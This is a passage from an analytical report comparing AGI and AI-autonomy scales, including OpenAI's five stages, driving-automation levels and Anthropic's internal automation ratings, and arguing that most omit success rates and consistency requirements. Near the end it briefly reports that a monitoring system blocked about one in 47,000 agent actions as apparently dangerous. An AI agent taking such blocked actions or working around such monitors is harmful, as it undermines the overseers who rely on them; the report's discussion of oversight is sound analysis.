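Burnell and colleagues propose a profile with no overall score, so they do not need to weight the ten faculties it covers. They expect a system with a significant weakness in even one faculty to be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. In their example profiles, a system below the human median on any faculty is likely to struggle in some real situations, and one above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many.

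Few people would fit the second profile, which is above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (0.5^10) would fit it. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the actual share would be larger, but still well below half. A system that beats the median on every faculty therefore has much more even abilities than a typical person. This supports Morris and colleagues' reluctance to require 100% of tasks, since a rule requiring median human performance on every task would exclude most humans.

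Burnell and colleagues explain how to calculate a percentile but mention the median and the 99th percentile only as examples of what a profile might show. They give no success rate.

### Averaging inside families, counting between them

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) combines averaging and counting. It scores systems from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including autonomy, planning, memory and generality. Its levels run from AAI-0 (fixed automation) through AAI-4 ("full AGI") to AAI-5 (superintelligence). The scale is modelled on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they can extract.

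Chojecki measures generality by sorting tasks into families and averaging the system's scores within each one. A family is "covered" if its average reaches a threshold, and the raw generality score is the share of families covered. This stops one large group of similar tasks from dominating the result, but the score then depends on how the tasks are grouped.

Suppose a tester sorts the imaginary agent's 100 tasks into ten families of ten and sets the threshold at the median adult's 70%. If six families contain only tasks the agent always completes, three contain only coin-flip tasks and one contains only tasks it always fails, the agent covers six families. If each family instead contains six tasks it always completes, three coin-flip tasks and one it always fails, the agent averages 75% in every family and covers all ten. Its generality is 60% or 100%, depending on how the tester sorted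 the tasks.

Chojecki then rescales the raw share, so a published generality score of 0.90 need not mean that a system covers nine families in ten. Testers choose a lower anchor, such as the result of a well-tuned AI system, and an upper anchor, such as the result of a team of experts, and score the system by where its raw share falls between them. If the anchors are 40% and 80% coverage, a system scores 0.90 by covering 76% of families. He requires testers to publish the anchors and keep them fixed for a period, so readers can calculate the raw share from the score.

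His two descriptions of the AAI-4 requirement differ. In the text, a system must match human professionals across all task families, but in the table of thresholds it needs a generality score of at least 0.90. A system that matched professionals in 19 of 20 families would fail the first requirement but might well meet the second.

For AAI-5, Chojecki requires a margin over teams of human experts. The system's average lead in a family, divided by the standard error of that lead, must reach a published threshold, for which he suggests 2. He requires coverage of at least 95% of families but also requires the margin in every family, which he notes makes the 95% redundant. He says he keeps it as a reminder.

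The margin measures how confident a tester can be that the system is ahead of the experts, and the lead itself can be small. Suppose the gap between system and experts varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. In a family of five tasks, the smallest size Chojecki allows, the system needs an average lead of about 18 points to reach a margin of 2. In a family of 500 tasks, a lead of less than 2 points is enough. "Superhuman" could therefore describe a system barely better than the experts, if the test has enough tasks.

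He also combines the ten axes into one index using a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them. A zero on any axis makes the whole index zero, so this rule penalizes missing abilities much more than the average in *A Definition of AGI* does. An equally weighted geometric mean of GPT-5's ten domain scores would be 0%, compared with an average of 57%. If GPT-5 earned one point out of 10 for memory storage, the average would rise to 58% and the geometric mean to about 49%, which is a large gain for a barely detectable ability.

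AAI-0 and AAI-1, the two lowest levels on Chojecki's scale, both require a score of 0 on the self-revision axis, which measures how far a system improves itself. Under the zero rule, every system at those levels has an index of 0, however well it works.

Chojecki's scheme includes more numbers than the others, but few are success rates. The clearest success rate is at AAI-1, where a system must use at least three tools with at least 60% success under mild changes to its environment. At higher levels, testers set their own quality thresholds for tasks. Chojecki runs tasks repeatedly under varying conditions and averages the results, so the score doesn't distinguish a system that always does a half-good job from one that alternates between perfect work and complete failure. The closest thing to a consistency requirement begins at AAI-2, where a system must keep at least 80% of its index for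 seven days without human repairs while its software environment changes.

### A floor and an average together

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus predict the date of a system that passes a list of tests in the question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A separate question covers a "weakly general" system and has easier tests. Both lists contain exact figures so that whoever settles the questions can answer yes or no.

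The harder question includes a set of question-and-answer tasks that Hendrycks and others developed. A system must reach at least 75% accuracy on every task and a mean of at least 90%. The floor excludes systems that are very weak in any subject, even if their mean is high, while the mean excludes systems that barely reach the floor on every task. A system that scores 75% on some tasks and 100% on the rest can meet the required mean only if no more than 40% of the tasks are at 75%.

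Hendrycks and his co-authors worry about a system that averages 90% but scores zero for memory storage. It would meet the condition on the mean but fail the one on the floor. The imaginary agent would fail both, with an average of 75% and 40 tasks below the floor. A floor treats 0% and 74% the same, so a tiny improvement from zero makes no difference, whereas it would raise Chojecki's geometric mean.

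This criterion states a success rate and a share of tasks, without using a percentile. For the easier question, a system must match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. It must also score at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than about 100 hours of play. The system has to pass every test on the list, so a high score on one can't make up for failing another.

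Repeated success gets much less attention. The easier question requires a system to "reliably" pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a person through conversation, but gives no pass rate. For the harder question, a single convincing demonstration is enough, and the same applies to assembling a model Ferrari from written instructions. A robot that assembled the model successfully once in ten attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 tries. Its developers could meet the condition by showing that one success, even though the robot usually fails.

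Exact criteria can also measure something narrower than their title suggests. A system could pass every test on the easier list and still be useless for most office work, while a very capable one might fail because no one had trained it on an old video game. The median forecast, which some people quote as a date for AGI, is a forecast of when a system will pass these tests.

### Is a fixed share arbitrary?

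The strongest reason for leaving the share of tasks open is that no number is obviously right, since nothing important changes between 89 tasks and 90. Chance also affects the result, because a tester can only sample the tasks that a system might face. If the rule is 90 tasks out of 100, a system that meets the standard on 85% of a large pool would pass about one time in ten, and a system that meets it on exactly 90% would fail about four times in ten. A number is even harder to defend if it is chosen before anybody has agreed on the task list, and Morris and colleagues want people from many organisations and disciplines to help build the benchmark.

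Morris and colleagues' own levels weaken their argument. The thresholds at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles are round numbers too, and a system at the 89th percentile hardly differs from one at the 90th. They set these thresholds anyway, because levels need them. Pass marks for professional exams are just as arbitrary at the margin, but examiners still publish them so that candidates know what they have to achieve.

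Leaving the share open also creates a practical problem, because readers assume different shares. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work", which doesn't specify a share either. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, which Ajeya Cotra edits, the author rejects the writer Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 already met that definition, and argues for clearer milestones. Specifying a share wouldn't settle such a dispute, since people would still disagree about which work to count and how well the model does it, but it would remove one source of disagreement.

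This ambiguity matters more when something depends on the level. Morris and colleagues want their levels to help policymakers and regulators find clear criteria. If a regulator imposed extra duties on any Competent AGI, the developer of the imaginary agent could avoid them by arguing that "most" means at least 90%. Because the published definition is consistent with either reading, the developer could also tell customers that "most" means more than half and advertise the agent as Expert.

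It is therefore better to call an arbitrary figure provisional than to give no figure. Testers could publish the share of tasks that a system passes at each level, along with the version of the task list, and let readers apply a stricter or looser cut-off. Readers would then see that the imaginary agent's rating falls sharply once the required share exceeds 60%. A regulator would still have to choose one cut-off, but could do so before the choice affected any particular developer's system.

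## OpenAI's five stages and the reliability they do not state

Morris and colleagues set a percentile but not a share of tasks. OpenAI's five stages set neither, and the public knows them mainly through the press. The company presented the scale to staff at an all-hands meeting on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward ‘Human-Level’ Problem Solving* (2024) cites a spokesperson confirming the meeting and describes the levels as a way to track progress towards software that outperforms people. The full article, which the South African news site TechCentral republished, adds that the scheme was a work in progress that OpenAI might still change.

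At the meeting, executives told staff that the company was at the first stage and close to the second. They also demonstrated a research project with GPT-4, then its leading model family. One person familiar with the discussion said OpenAI thought the project showed some human-like reasoning.

Axios lists the short definitions of the stages from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced, while the text of Bloomberg's article describes the stages more fully.

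| Stage | OpenAI's short definition | Bloomberg's fuller description | Reliability quantities named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | Conversational language | Can interact with people in conversational language | None |
| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools | Rank |
| 3. Agents | Can take actions | Can spend several days acting for a user | None |
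| 4. Innovators | Can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations | None |
| 5. Organizations | Can do the work of an organization | The same | Rank and task share, loosely |

None of OpenAI's five stages specifies a success rate, a percentile, a share of tasks or a level of consistency. The first stage requires only conversation, so a chatbot that converses fluently but invents facts has reached it.

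Reasoners comes closest to a testable standard because its definition specifies whom to compare the system with, and that this person has no tools, a detail Morris and colleagues leave open. But it doesn't give the person's field, and a historian and a chemist would do very differently on "basic" chemistry problems. It also gives no success rate, so the score needed to meet it depends on how hard the questions are, as with a percentile. According to a video commentary from October 2024, *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'*, people with doctoral-level training average about 60% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A system could therefore get about four in ten of those questions wrong and still match them.

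The two descriptions of Innovators set different standards, since a program that searches old patents can aid in invention without inventing anything. A low success rate may matter less at this stage than at the others. A system that proposes 1,000 new compounds, one of which works, is valuable to a laboratory that can test them quickly but nearly useless to one that needs a year for each.

"The work of an organization" could mean running a corner shop or a hospital. Since an organization does many different tasks, the phrase suggests that the system must manage nearly all of them, but it doesn't specify what share, or how well run the organization is.

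### Several days of action

"Several days" is a length of time and doesn't set a success rate. An agent that works on a tax return from Monday to Thursday and gets it wrong has still spent several days taking actions for its user. The ten tasks out of 100 that the imaginary agent always fails would show this ability just as well as the 60 it always completes, provided it kept working for long enough.

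It also isn't clear whether the days measure how long the agent runs or how much human work it completes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to mean human work at the company's developer conference in October 2024. In the transcript in Latent Space's *Building AGI in Real Time (OpenAI Dev Day 2024)* (2024), he talks about agents doing the equivalent of several days of human effort and predicts that they will finish a month's work in an hour. If the days are running time, an agent that fast might never qualify. A time horizon avoids both problems because it gives the length of a task in skilled-human time together with a success rate.

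The missing success rate matters more as jobs get longer. If a job has 100 steps that must all be right, and the agent has the same probability of getting each step right regardless of the others, its probability of completing the job is the probability for one step raised to the 100th power.

| Success rate per step | Jobs finished, 10 steps | Jobs finished, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | about 1 in 38,000 |
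| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

An agent that is right 99 times in 100 would finish only 37% of these jobs, while one that makes a tenth as many errors would finish 90%. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said at the 2024 conference that the company often knew a capability was coming but not whether the next model would be 90% or 99% accurate, and that the difference changed what kind of product it could build.

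The calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, because agents can notice and fix mistakes. If the 99% agent fixed nine of every ten errors, it would leave an error on only one step in 1,000 and finish 90% of the jobs. Errors may also be concentrated in a few jobs. An agent that misreads its instructions may get every step of one job wrong and every step of the next 99 right, so it would succeed on 99% of steps and also finish 99% of jobs.

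In a16z's *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), an interviewer suggested to OpenAI's research leaders, Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki, that as a model takes more steps, later ones, such as the tenth, are less likely to be accurate. The reply was that reasoning lets a model try an approach, see it fail and try another, much as a person does with a mathematics problem. That works well in mathematics, where a failed attempt only wastes time. It doesn't help with a mistake the agent never notices or can't undo. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which describes the model behind an early web-browsing agent, lists buying the wrong item and permanently deleting an important document among the possible mistakes.

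### What OpenAI has said about reaching the stages

In September 2024, shortly after OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem before answering, Altman said that it was taking the company to the beginning of stage 2. According to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024), he expected stage 2 to make stage 3 possible "relatively quickly". About two weeks later, at the developer conference, he said that OpenAI had "clearly" reached stage 2 with o1. He said that the model was very smart and could do impressive things, but he gave no test score or comparison with people who have doctorates.

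The maker of the 2024 video, who also created SimpleBench, a reasoning test on which people outscored the models of the time, thought the claim defensible. He argued that it had become easier to write a reasoning problem that o1 solves and an educated adult fails than the reverse. He acknowledged that o1-preview scored only 7.7% on SciCode, a test of programming for real scientific research, but thought SciCode a better test of stage 4 than of stage 2. Someone who took "a person with a doctorate" to mean a working physicist might disagree, and the definition of a Reasoner doesn't settle the question.

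The claim about stage 3 came with more evidence. On 23 January 2025 OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that uses a web browser for tasks such as booking a table or ordering groceries. In GoTranscript's *AI Operator Launch* (2025), a rough transcript of the launch, Altman calls it "the beginning of our step into agents" and refers to level 3 of the company's tiers. He was claiming that OpenAI had started on the stage, not that it had completed it.

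OpenAI published results for the underlying model on the same day. It completed 38.1% of the tasks on OSWorld, against 72.4% for people, and 58.1% on WebArena, a test of using realistic websites, against 78.2% for people. OpenAI wrote that it didn't expect the model to perform reliably in all scenarios yet. It also published the results of trying eight prompts ten times each:

| Prompt | Successes in 10 attempts |
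|---|---|
| Find and summarise pages about bears on Britannica | 10 |
| Put a shopping list into the app Todoist | 10 |
| Make a Spotify playlist of 1990s songs | 10 |
| Find a deal on a particular soft drink | 9 |
| Find a concert hall in London, with detailed hints | 8 |
| Format a short text in an unfamiliar web editor | 4 |
| Find a house in Seattle that meets several conditions | 3 |
| Find a concert hall in London, with fewer hints | 3 |

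Operator succeeded in 57 of 80 attempts, or 71%, but it succeeded every time on only three of the prompts. OpenAI chose the prompts to show strengths and weaknesses, so the 71% doesn't estimate how Operator would do on other work. The two searches for a concert hall are more informative, because the request was much the same but Operator's success rate fell from 80% to 30% when the prompt gave less guidance about times and how to use the website.

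This table gives a success rate on named tasks over repeated attempts, which the definition of stage 3 lacks. But the tasks would take a person only minutes. The results support the claim that OpenAI had started building agents, but they don't show whether an agent could act for several days.

OpenAI also had Operator ask for confirmation before placing an order or sending an email, decline banking transactions, and require the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites. At the 2024 conference, Altman had said that agents controlling a computer would face a "very high bar" for robustness and reliability, and that he thought safety and trust would take longer than capability. This amounts to a reliability requirement for stage 3 systems, but OpenAI didn't add it to the stage's definition.

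Whether OpenAI has reached stage 4 is less clear. At the conference Altman was less certain when AI would greatly speed up scientific discovery, though he didn't expect it to take long. A year later Chen and Pachocki said they wanted future tests of their models to involve actual discoveries. Since then OpenAI has reported scientific results, including an improved result on gaps between prime numbers that its model GPT-6 Astra helped produce. This could count as aiding in invention, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced reaching stage 4.

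OpenAI may have stopped using the scale in public. At the 2024 conference, Altman said the company had adopted the levels because the word "AGI" had become overloaded. By September 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, was using the word again. He told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether the model qualified. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) mentions no stages in its account of the briefing. It adds that nobody yet knew how well Astra would handle advanced real-world tasks without critical errors.

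### The charter's definition of AGI

The stages don't include AGI, so Brockman's claim has to be based on something else. OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify how much work counts as "most", or whether to measure work by the number of tasks, hours or wages. It also doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform, at what percentile, or with what success rate and consistency.

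If the imaginary agent's 100 tasks made up all economically valuable work, then on one reading it would outperform humans at most of that work, because it outperforms the median skilled adult on 60 of the tasks. It would also fail 25 of every 100 attempts, and whether it is "highly autonomous" would depend on whether somebody has to find those failures.

According to Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI is turning its attention to 'superintelligence'*, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft once also defined AGI numerically, as systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A tester could check this figure against financial accounts, but it measures profit rather than reliability. A cheap assistant that hundreds of millions of people use for low-stakes questions might earn that much while making frequent mistakes.

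OpenAI's definition of AGI affected its contract with Microsoft. Goldman (July 2024) explained in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licences covered only earlier technology. The board could make that decision without establishing how often the system succeeds.

In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) reads Brockman's statement, which wasn't a board decision or a test result, as a historical claim that people may one day look back on Astra as the start of an era. He thinks the public evidence doesn't yet show superiority at most economically valuable work.

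### The automated research intern

Three days after the Astra launch, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now has an "automated research intern", meaning an AI system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman had set a September 2026 deadline for this milestone the previous October, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026). OpenAI doesn't connect the milestone to its five stages, so the announcement isn't evidence that the company has reached any of them.

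The definition gives a duration, a kind of task and a division of labour. It measures the duration in a skilled researcher's time, which is clearer than "several days". But it gives no success rate, and "can carry out" doesn't specify how often the work must succeed.

OpenAI published several measurements alongside the claim. By mid-August 2026 its research staff were using agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Both figures measure use, so an agent that runs all night and produces nothing useful adds to them. eWeek similarly says that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

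The success measurements are closer to a reliability requirement. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several of these groups. The announcement shows the rates only in charts, which exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. Neither the announcement's text nor the definition sets a success rate that an intern must reach.

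The text does report that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this as frequent human input on difficult tasks.

This figure covers only successes, so it doesn't measure how often agents failed. More than half of the successes included an intervention, so fewer than half of the attempts with a clear outcome succeeded without help, even if every attempt succeeded. If some attempts failed, the upper limit on unaided success is lower. For example, if 60 of 100 attempts succeeded and 33 of those 60 needed help, the agents' success rate would be 60% with a researcher steering when needed and 27% without help.

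Some of the 33 might have succeeded anyway, since researchers may step in to save time. The figure is also consistent with OpenAI's claim, because the definition includes human direction. But the figure covers only tasks of up to one working day, while the definition extends to tasks of a few days. OpenAI writes that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so agents probably need the most help with the longest tasks in the definition.

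Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. The complaint is fair because the definition has no pass mark, so an outsider couldn't check the result even with all of OpenAI's data. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. It accepts that measures of success would be more informative about research progress than measures of use, but finds them harder to develop and validate. It also wants the law to require companies to track and publish their progress towards AI that improves itself, which would need a definition that different companies could apply in the same way.

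### Does a ladder for staff need a test?

Critics made similar complaints when the five stages appeared. Axios suggested that OpenAI might be replacing one vague term with another, since "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to specify as AGI. Goldman asked whether AGI belonged at stage 5, at stage 4 if a system helped to cure cancer, or at a stage 6 that OpenAI hadn't announced. She thought the company might skip a level or two and suddenly declare AGI.

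Goldman suspected that the Microsoft agreement gave OpenAI a motive to declare AGI, because Microsoft would then lose its rights to the technology. The maker of the 2024 video suspected that the agreement instead encouraged OpenAI to push AGI as far away as possible, and wondered whether this explained why the scale runs all the way up to whole organizations. Neither had direct evidence of OpenAI's motives, and the scale's wording is loose enough that a company with either motive could use it.

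A defender could answer that the stages were never meant as a test. Altman used the word "roughly" when he listed them at the 2024 conference. He described progress as a smooth curve and said people would probably never agree on when AGI had arrived. On this view, a stage is a label for the kind of product a company is working on and, like "early-stage start-up", needs no pass mark. Staff could understand from the labels, without a number, that OpenAI expected to move from conversation to reasoning and then to action. A precise threshold might have done harm if teams had worked towards the number instead of useful products.

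This is a good defence of the slide at the staff meeting, but a weaker one of what came afterwards. OpenAI planned from the start to show the levels to investors and others outside the company, and Altman later told developers that the company had clearly reached stage 2. Developers deciding whether to build on a model need to know how often it will fail. They could learn some of this from Operator's trial results, but not from the label "level 3".

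## Driving automation levels and the agent scales modelled on them

OpenAI's stages describe what a system can do. Autonomy scales describe what a person still has to do, and several of them borrow from SAE J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into six levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that regulators of self-driving cars have typically used this scheme to match their guidance to a vehicle's level. They summarise the levels in this way:

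| Level | Name | What the vehicle does | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Nothing | All the driving |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Runs a single system that assists the driver | Drives with its help |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Combines several automated functions | Remains engaged |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Handles all aspects of driving under certain conditions | Must be ready to take control |
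| 4 | High Driving Automation | Performs all driving functions under specific conditions | Does not need to intervene |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Performs all driving functions under all conditions | Is not needed |

A vehicle's level therefore depends on who drives, who must be ready to take over, and under what conditions. The level descriptions include no success rate or crash rate, and are easiest to read as accounts of how the maker designed the vehicle to share the driving. A car designed to need an engaged driver remains at Level 2 even if it goes ten years without an accident, and a taxi designed to need no driver within one city fits Level 4 even if it crashes more often than the Level 2 car.

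The phrase "no driver intervention needed" comes closest to a reliability requirement, but it doesn't specify how often a vehicle may fail before it counts as needing a driver. A taxi that strands its passengers on one trip in 500 might or might not qualify.

The operating conditions partly serve as a reliability requirement. Suppose a car completes 99.9% of its trips without help in dry weather but only 95% in heavy snow. If its maker limits automated driving to dry weather, the success rate within the permitted conditions is 99.9%, although the software hasn't improved. The level doesn't indicate how far the maker narrowed the conditions or what success rate it was aiming for. A shuttle that runs along one private road can be at Level 4, while a car that can drive on nearly every motorway but hands control back to its driver is at Level 3.

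Leaving a success rate out of the level definitions probably matters less for cars than for AI agents. Driving is one activity, people broadly agree on what counts as a crash, and regulators can count crashes separately from the levels. An office agent may do hundreds of kinds of work, and people often disagree about whether it did a job properly. An agent scale that copies the driving levels also omits a success rate, but has no crash statistics to make up for it.

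### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's six levels

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the driving levels to AI agents in general. They replace the driver with a "principal", the person or group that directs the system, though in some cases the principal may be another AI system.

| Level | What the AI system can do | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0 No autonomy | Only what the principal dictates | Controls everything |
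| A.1 Restricted | A single automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2 Partial | A range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control |
| A.3 Intermediate | The majority of tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4 High | All tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees it when those circumstances don't hold |
| A.5 Full | All tasks | Nothing |

The levels rise with the share of tasks the system performs by itself, from one to a range, a majority and all. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give no success rate at any level, so a tester has to decide what "can perform" means. The imaginary agent that always completes 60 tasks out of 100, completes 30 half the time and always fails 10 can perform 60 tasks if "can" means always and 90 if it means sometimes. Both are majorities, so the agent reaches A.3 either way.

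The agent could also reach A.4 if its developer defines "certain circumstances" as the 60 tasks it always completes. The agent then performs all tasks in those circumstances, and the principal takes over for the other 40, which the developer has excluded as the car maker excluded snow. This may be the safest way to use the agent, but its A.4 rating then reflects a good match between the agent and its work and does not mean the agent is better than one at A.3.

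Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents on autonomy, generality, goal complexity and efficacy. They use "efficacy" to mean an agent's power to change its surroundings, so an agent that always makes mistakes can still have some efficacy. Their scale for it runs from E.0, for a system that only observes, to E.5, for one with comprehensive control over a physical environment. E.3 covers both agents with a limited set of actions in the physical world and agents with more power that can affect the world only through people.

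This measure affects how much reliability a user needs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI adviser that recommends trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. If both are wrong 5% of the time, a person can catch the first adviser's errors before they cost anything. A single required success rate for all A.4 agents would be too strict for some and too lenient for others, which is a reason not to build a fixed rate into an autonomy level.

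They consider full autonomy (A.5) undesirable because the principal loses control, unless the system's effects are wholly contained, it is robustly aligned with what people want, and its capabilities are significantly limited. A high success rate is not one of these conditions, and it wouldn't be enough, since a system could reliably do something its principal no longer wants.

### DeepMind's autonomy ladder

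Morris and colleagues' autonomy scale also has six levels: no AI, then AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and a fully autonomous agent. They list the performance levels likely to make each kind of use possible, which for full autonomy are Exceptional AGI and above.

This adds a percentile to an autonomy scale, but as on the performance scale, the percentile doesn't determine the success rate. An Exceptional system can still fail three times in ten at the hypothetical fault-finding task. It also needs that rank on only "most" tasks, so it could be weak at some of the tasks it does alone.

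The link between capability and autonomy is also a judgement about what is sensible, not a condition that defines the autonomy level. If a company lets a poor system run unsupervised, the system is fully autonomous, even though Morris and colleagues consider that premature. They are right that people should usually want more capability before giving up control, but Exceptional AGI is far more than a narrow job needs. A program that sorts incoming post can run alone if it is accurate enough.

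Feng and colleagues argue that powerful models make agents more effective at every level of autonomy, not mainly at the highest ones. This includes levels where the user does most of the work, so a rise in capability doesn't have to lead to a rise in autonomy.

### The automation levels behind Anthropic's index

The levels that Anthropic used in September 2026 to rate its own AI research come from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, a proposal published in June 2026. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 US jobs and the tasks they involve. Epoch AI found O\*NET's tasks too broad for tracking AI research, so it listed more than sixty of its own, such as monitoring a training run, and rated how much current AI automates each one.

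| Rating | How much AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Marginal help, such as looking things up |
| 2 | Assists with parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates, doing large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result |
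| 5 | Works autonomously from end to end, with little or no human involvement |

None of the levels specifies a success rate. Suppose a researcher asks an AI system for ten test scripts, and six work on the first try. She points out what is wrong with the other four, and the system fixes them. This system fits level 4 because it did most of the work while she supervised, but a system that got all ten right on the first try would fit it too. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and suggests that internal benchmarks could be a better way to assign them.

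Anthropic applied the levels, which it labels AL0 to AL5, on a larger scale. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, including 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model judged the automation level.

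Anthropic rated 26% of the work at AL4 and more than 90% at AL3 or above. None reached AL5, so roughly 64% or more must be at AL3. Because Anthropic rates each kind of task and publishes the shares, readers can see the mixture of levels that a single general rating would hide. The 26% is a result rather than a share that Claude is required to reach.

The 26% figure also does not measure how often Claude succeeds. It was under 1% in February, and much of the rise could be due to better models or to researchers becoming willing to hand over more work and correct more mistakes. A success rate for each level, or a count of how often supervisors had to step in, would help separate these explanations.

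Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. These evaluators could check whether the judge model applied the levels correctly, but they would still need to decide how to rate a task Claude often has to redo.

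Another figure in the same announcement resembles a failure rate, but it covers only actions that looked dangerous. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions its agents made in August, or over 21,000 actions. The monitor isn't meant to catch an agent that misreads a chart and writes a confident but useless summary of it.

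IT之家 compares AL0 to AL5 with the ratings for self-driving cars. The comparison works well for level 5, since neither an AL5 system nor an SAE Level 5 car needs a person, but it is misleading for level 4. An SAE Level 4 car doesn't need a driver within its operating conditions, whereas at AL4 a person supervises, corrects and approves. That is closer to SAE Level 2, where the driver must remain engaged. A reader who knew the driving levels and heard that Claude had reached "level 4" on a quarter of Anthropic's research might think nobody was checking that work.

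### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define their levels by the user's role and list the controls that an agent must offer at each level. Their examples date from June 2025.

| Level | User's role | Controls the agent must offer | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work, and starts or approves each action | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Either side can hand over control, and both can see progress | OpenAI's Operator |
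| 3 | Consultant | The agent can ask for detailed feedback, beyond simple approval | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks before consequential actions, and the user can set the conditions for asking | Devin, a programming agent |
| 5 | Observer | An emergency off switch | The AI Scientist, a research agent |

To show that autonomy is a design choice, the paper describes one agent, with the same model, tools and computer, handling the same request at all five levels. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At Level 1, the user runs the searches, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand. At Level 2, the user and the agent divide the work, and the user can rewrite anything the agent produces. At Level 3, the agent plans and does most of the work but asks which areas of the literature to explore further.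 At Level 4, it asks only for things like a password or agreement on the report's format. At Level 5, the user submits the request and receives a finished report.

Feng and colleagues don't require any particular reliability at each level, but they mention it as a reason to choose one level over another, and the user's help can make the result more reliable. Level 1 suits expert work where mistakes have serious consequences, and Level 2 may be better when the agent "cannot reliably complete certain classes of tasks". Level 4 suits work with many small, low-stakes decisions. At Level 5, simple errors can build up over many steps because the user can't correct them, and they suspect that the risks outweigh the benefits in most cases.

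An agent's level doesn't guarantee that a human is involved, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the request, and that can be another AI system. An agent that seeks approval for every purchase is at Level 4 even if a second agent gives the approval.

The next table shows whether each scale states, names or omits each of the four quantities in a reliability requirement. The row for the driving levels is based on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary.

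| Scale | Success rate | Percentile | Task share | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | Unstated | Unstated | Stated from Level 3 up ("all") | Unstated |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Unstated | Unstated | Stated at A.1, A.4 and A.5, named at A.2 and A.3 | Unstated |
| DeepMind's autonomy ladder | Unstated | Stated, through the performance levels | Named ("most") | Unstated |
| Epoch AI's ratings, used by Anthropic | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
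| Feng and colleagues' roles | Unstated | Unstated | Named at Level 3 ("most"), stated at Level 5 ("all") | Unstated |
| Feng and colleagues' test | Named (T) | Unstated | Stated ("all main tasks") | Unstated |

### Adding help until the agent succeeds

A success rate appears only in the last row. Feng and colleagues' test, which they call an assisted evaluation, measures the least help an agent needs to succeed often enough, whereas ordinary benchmarks measure how often it succeeds alone. A standby user, who can be a person or another AI system, records every kind of help.

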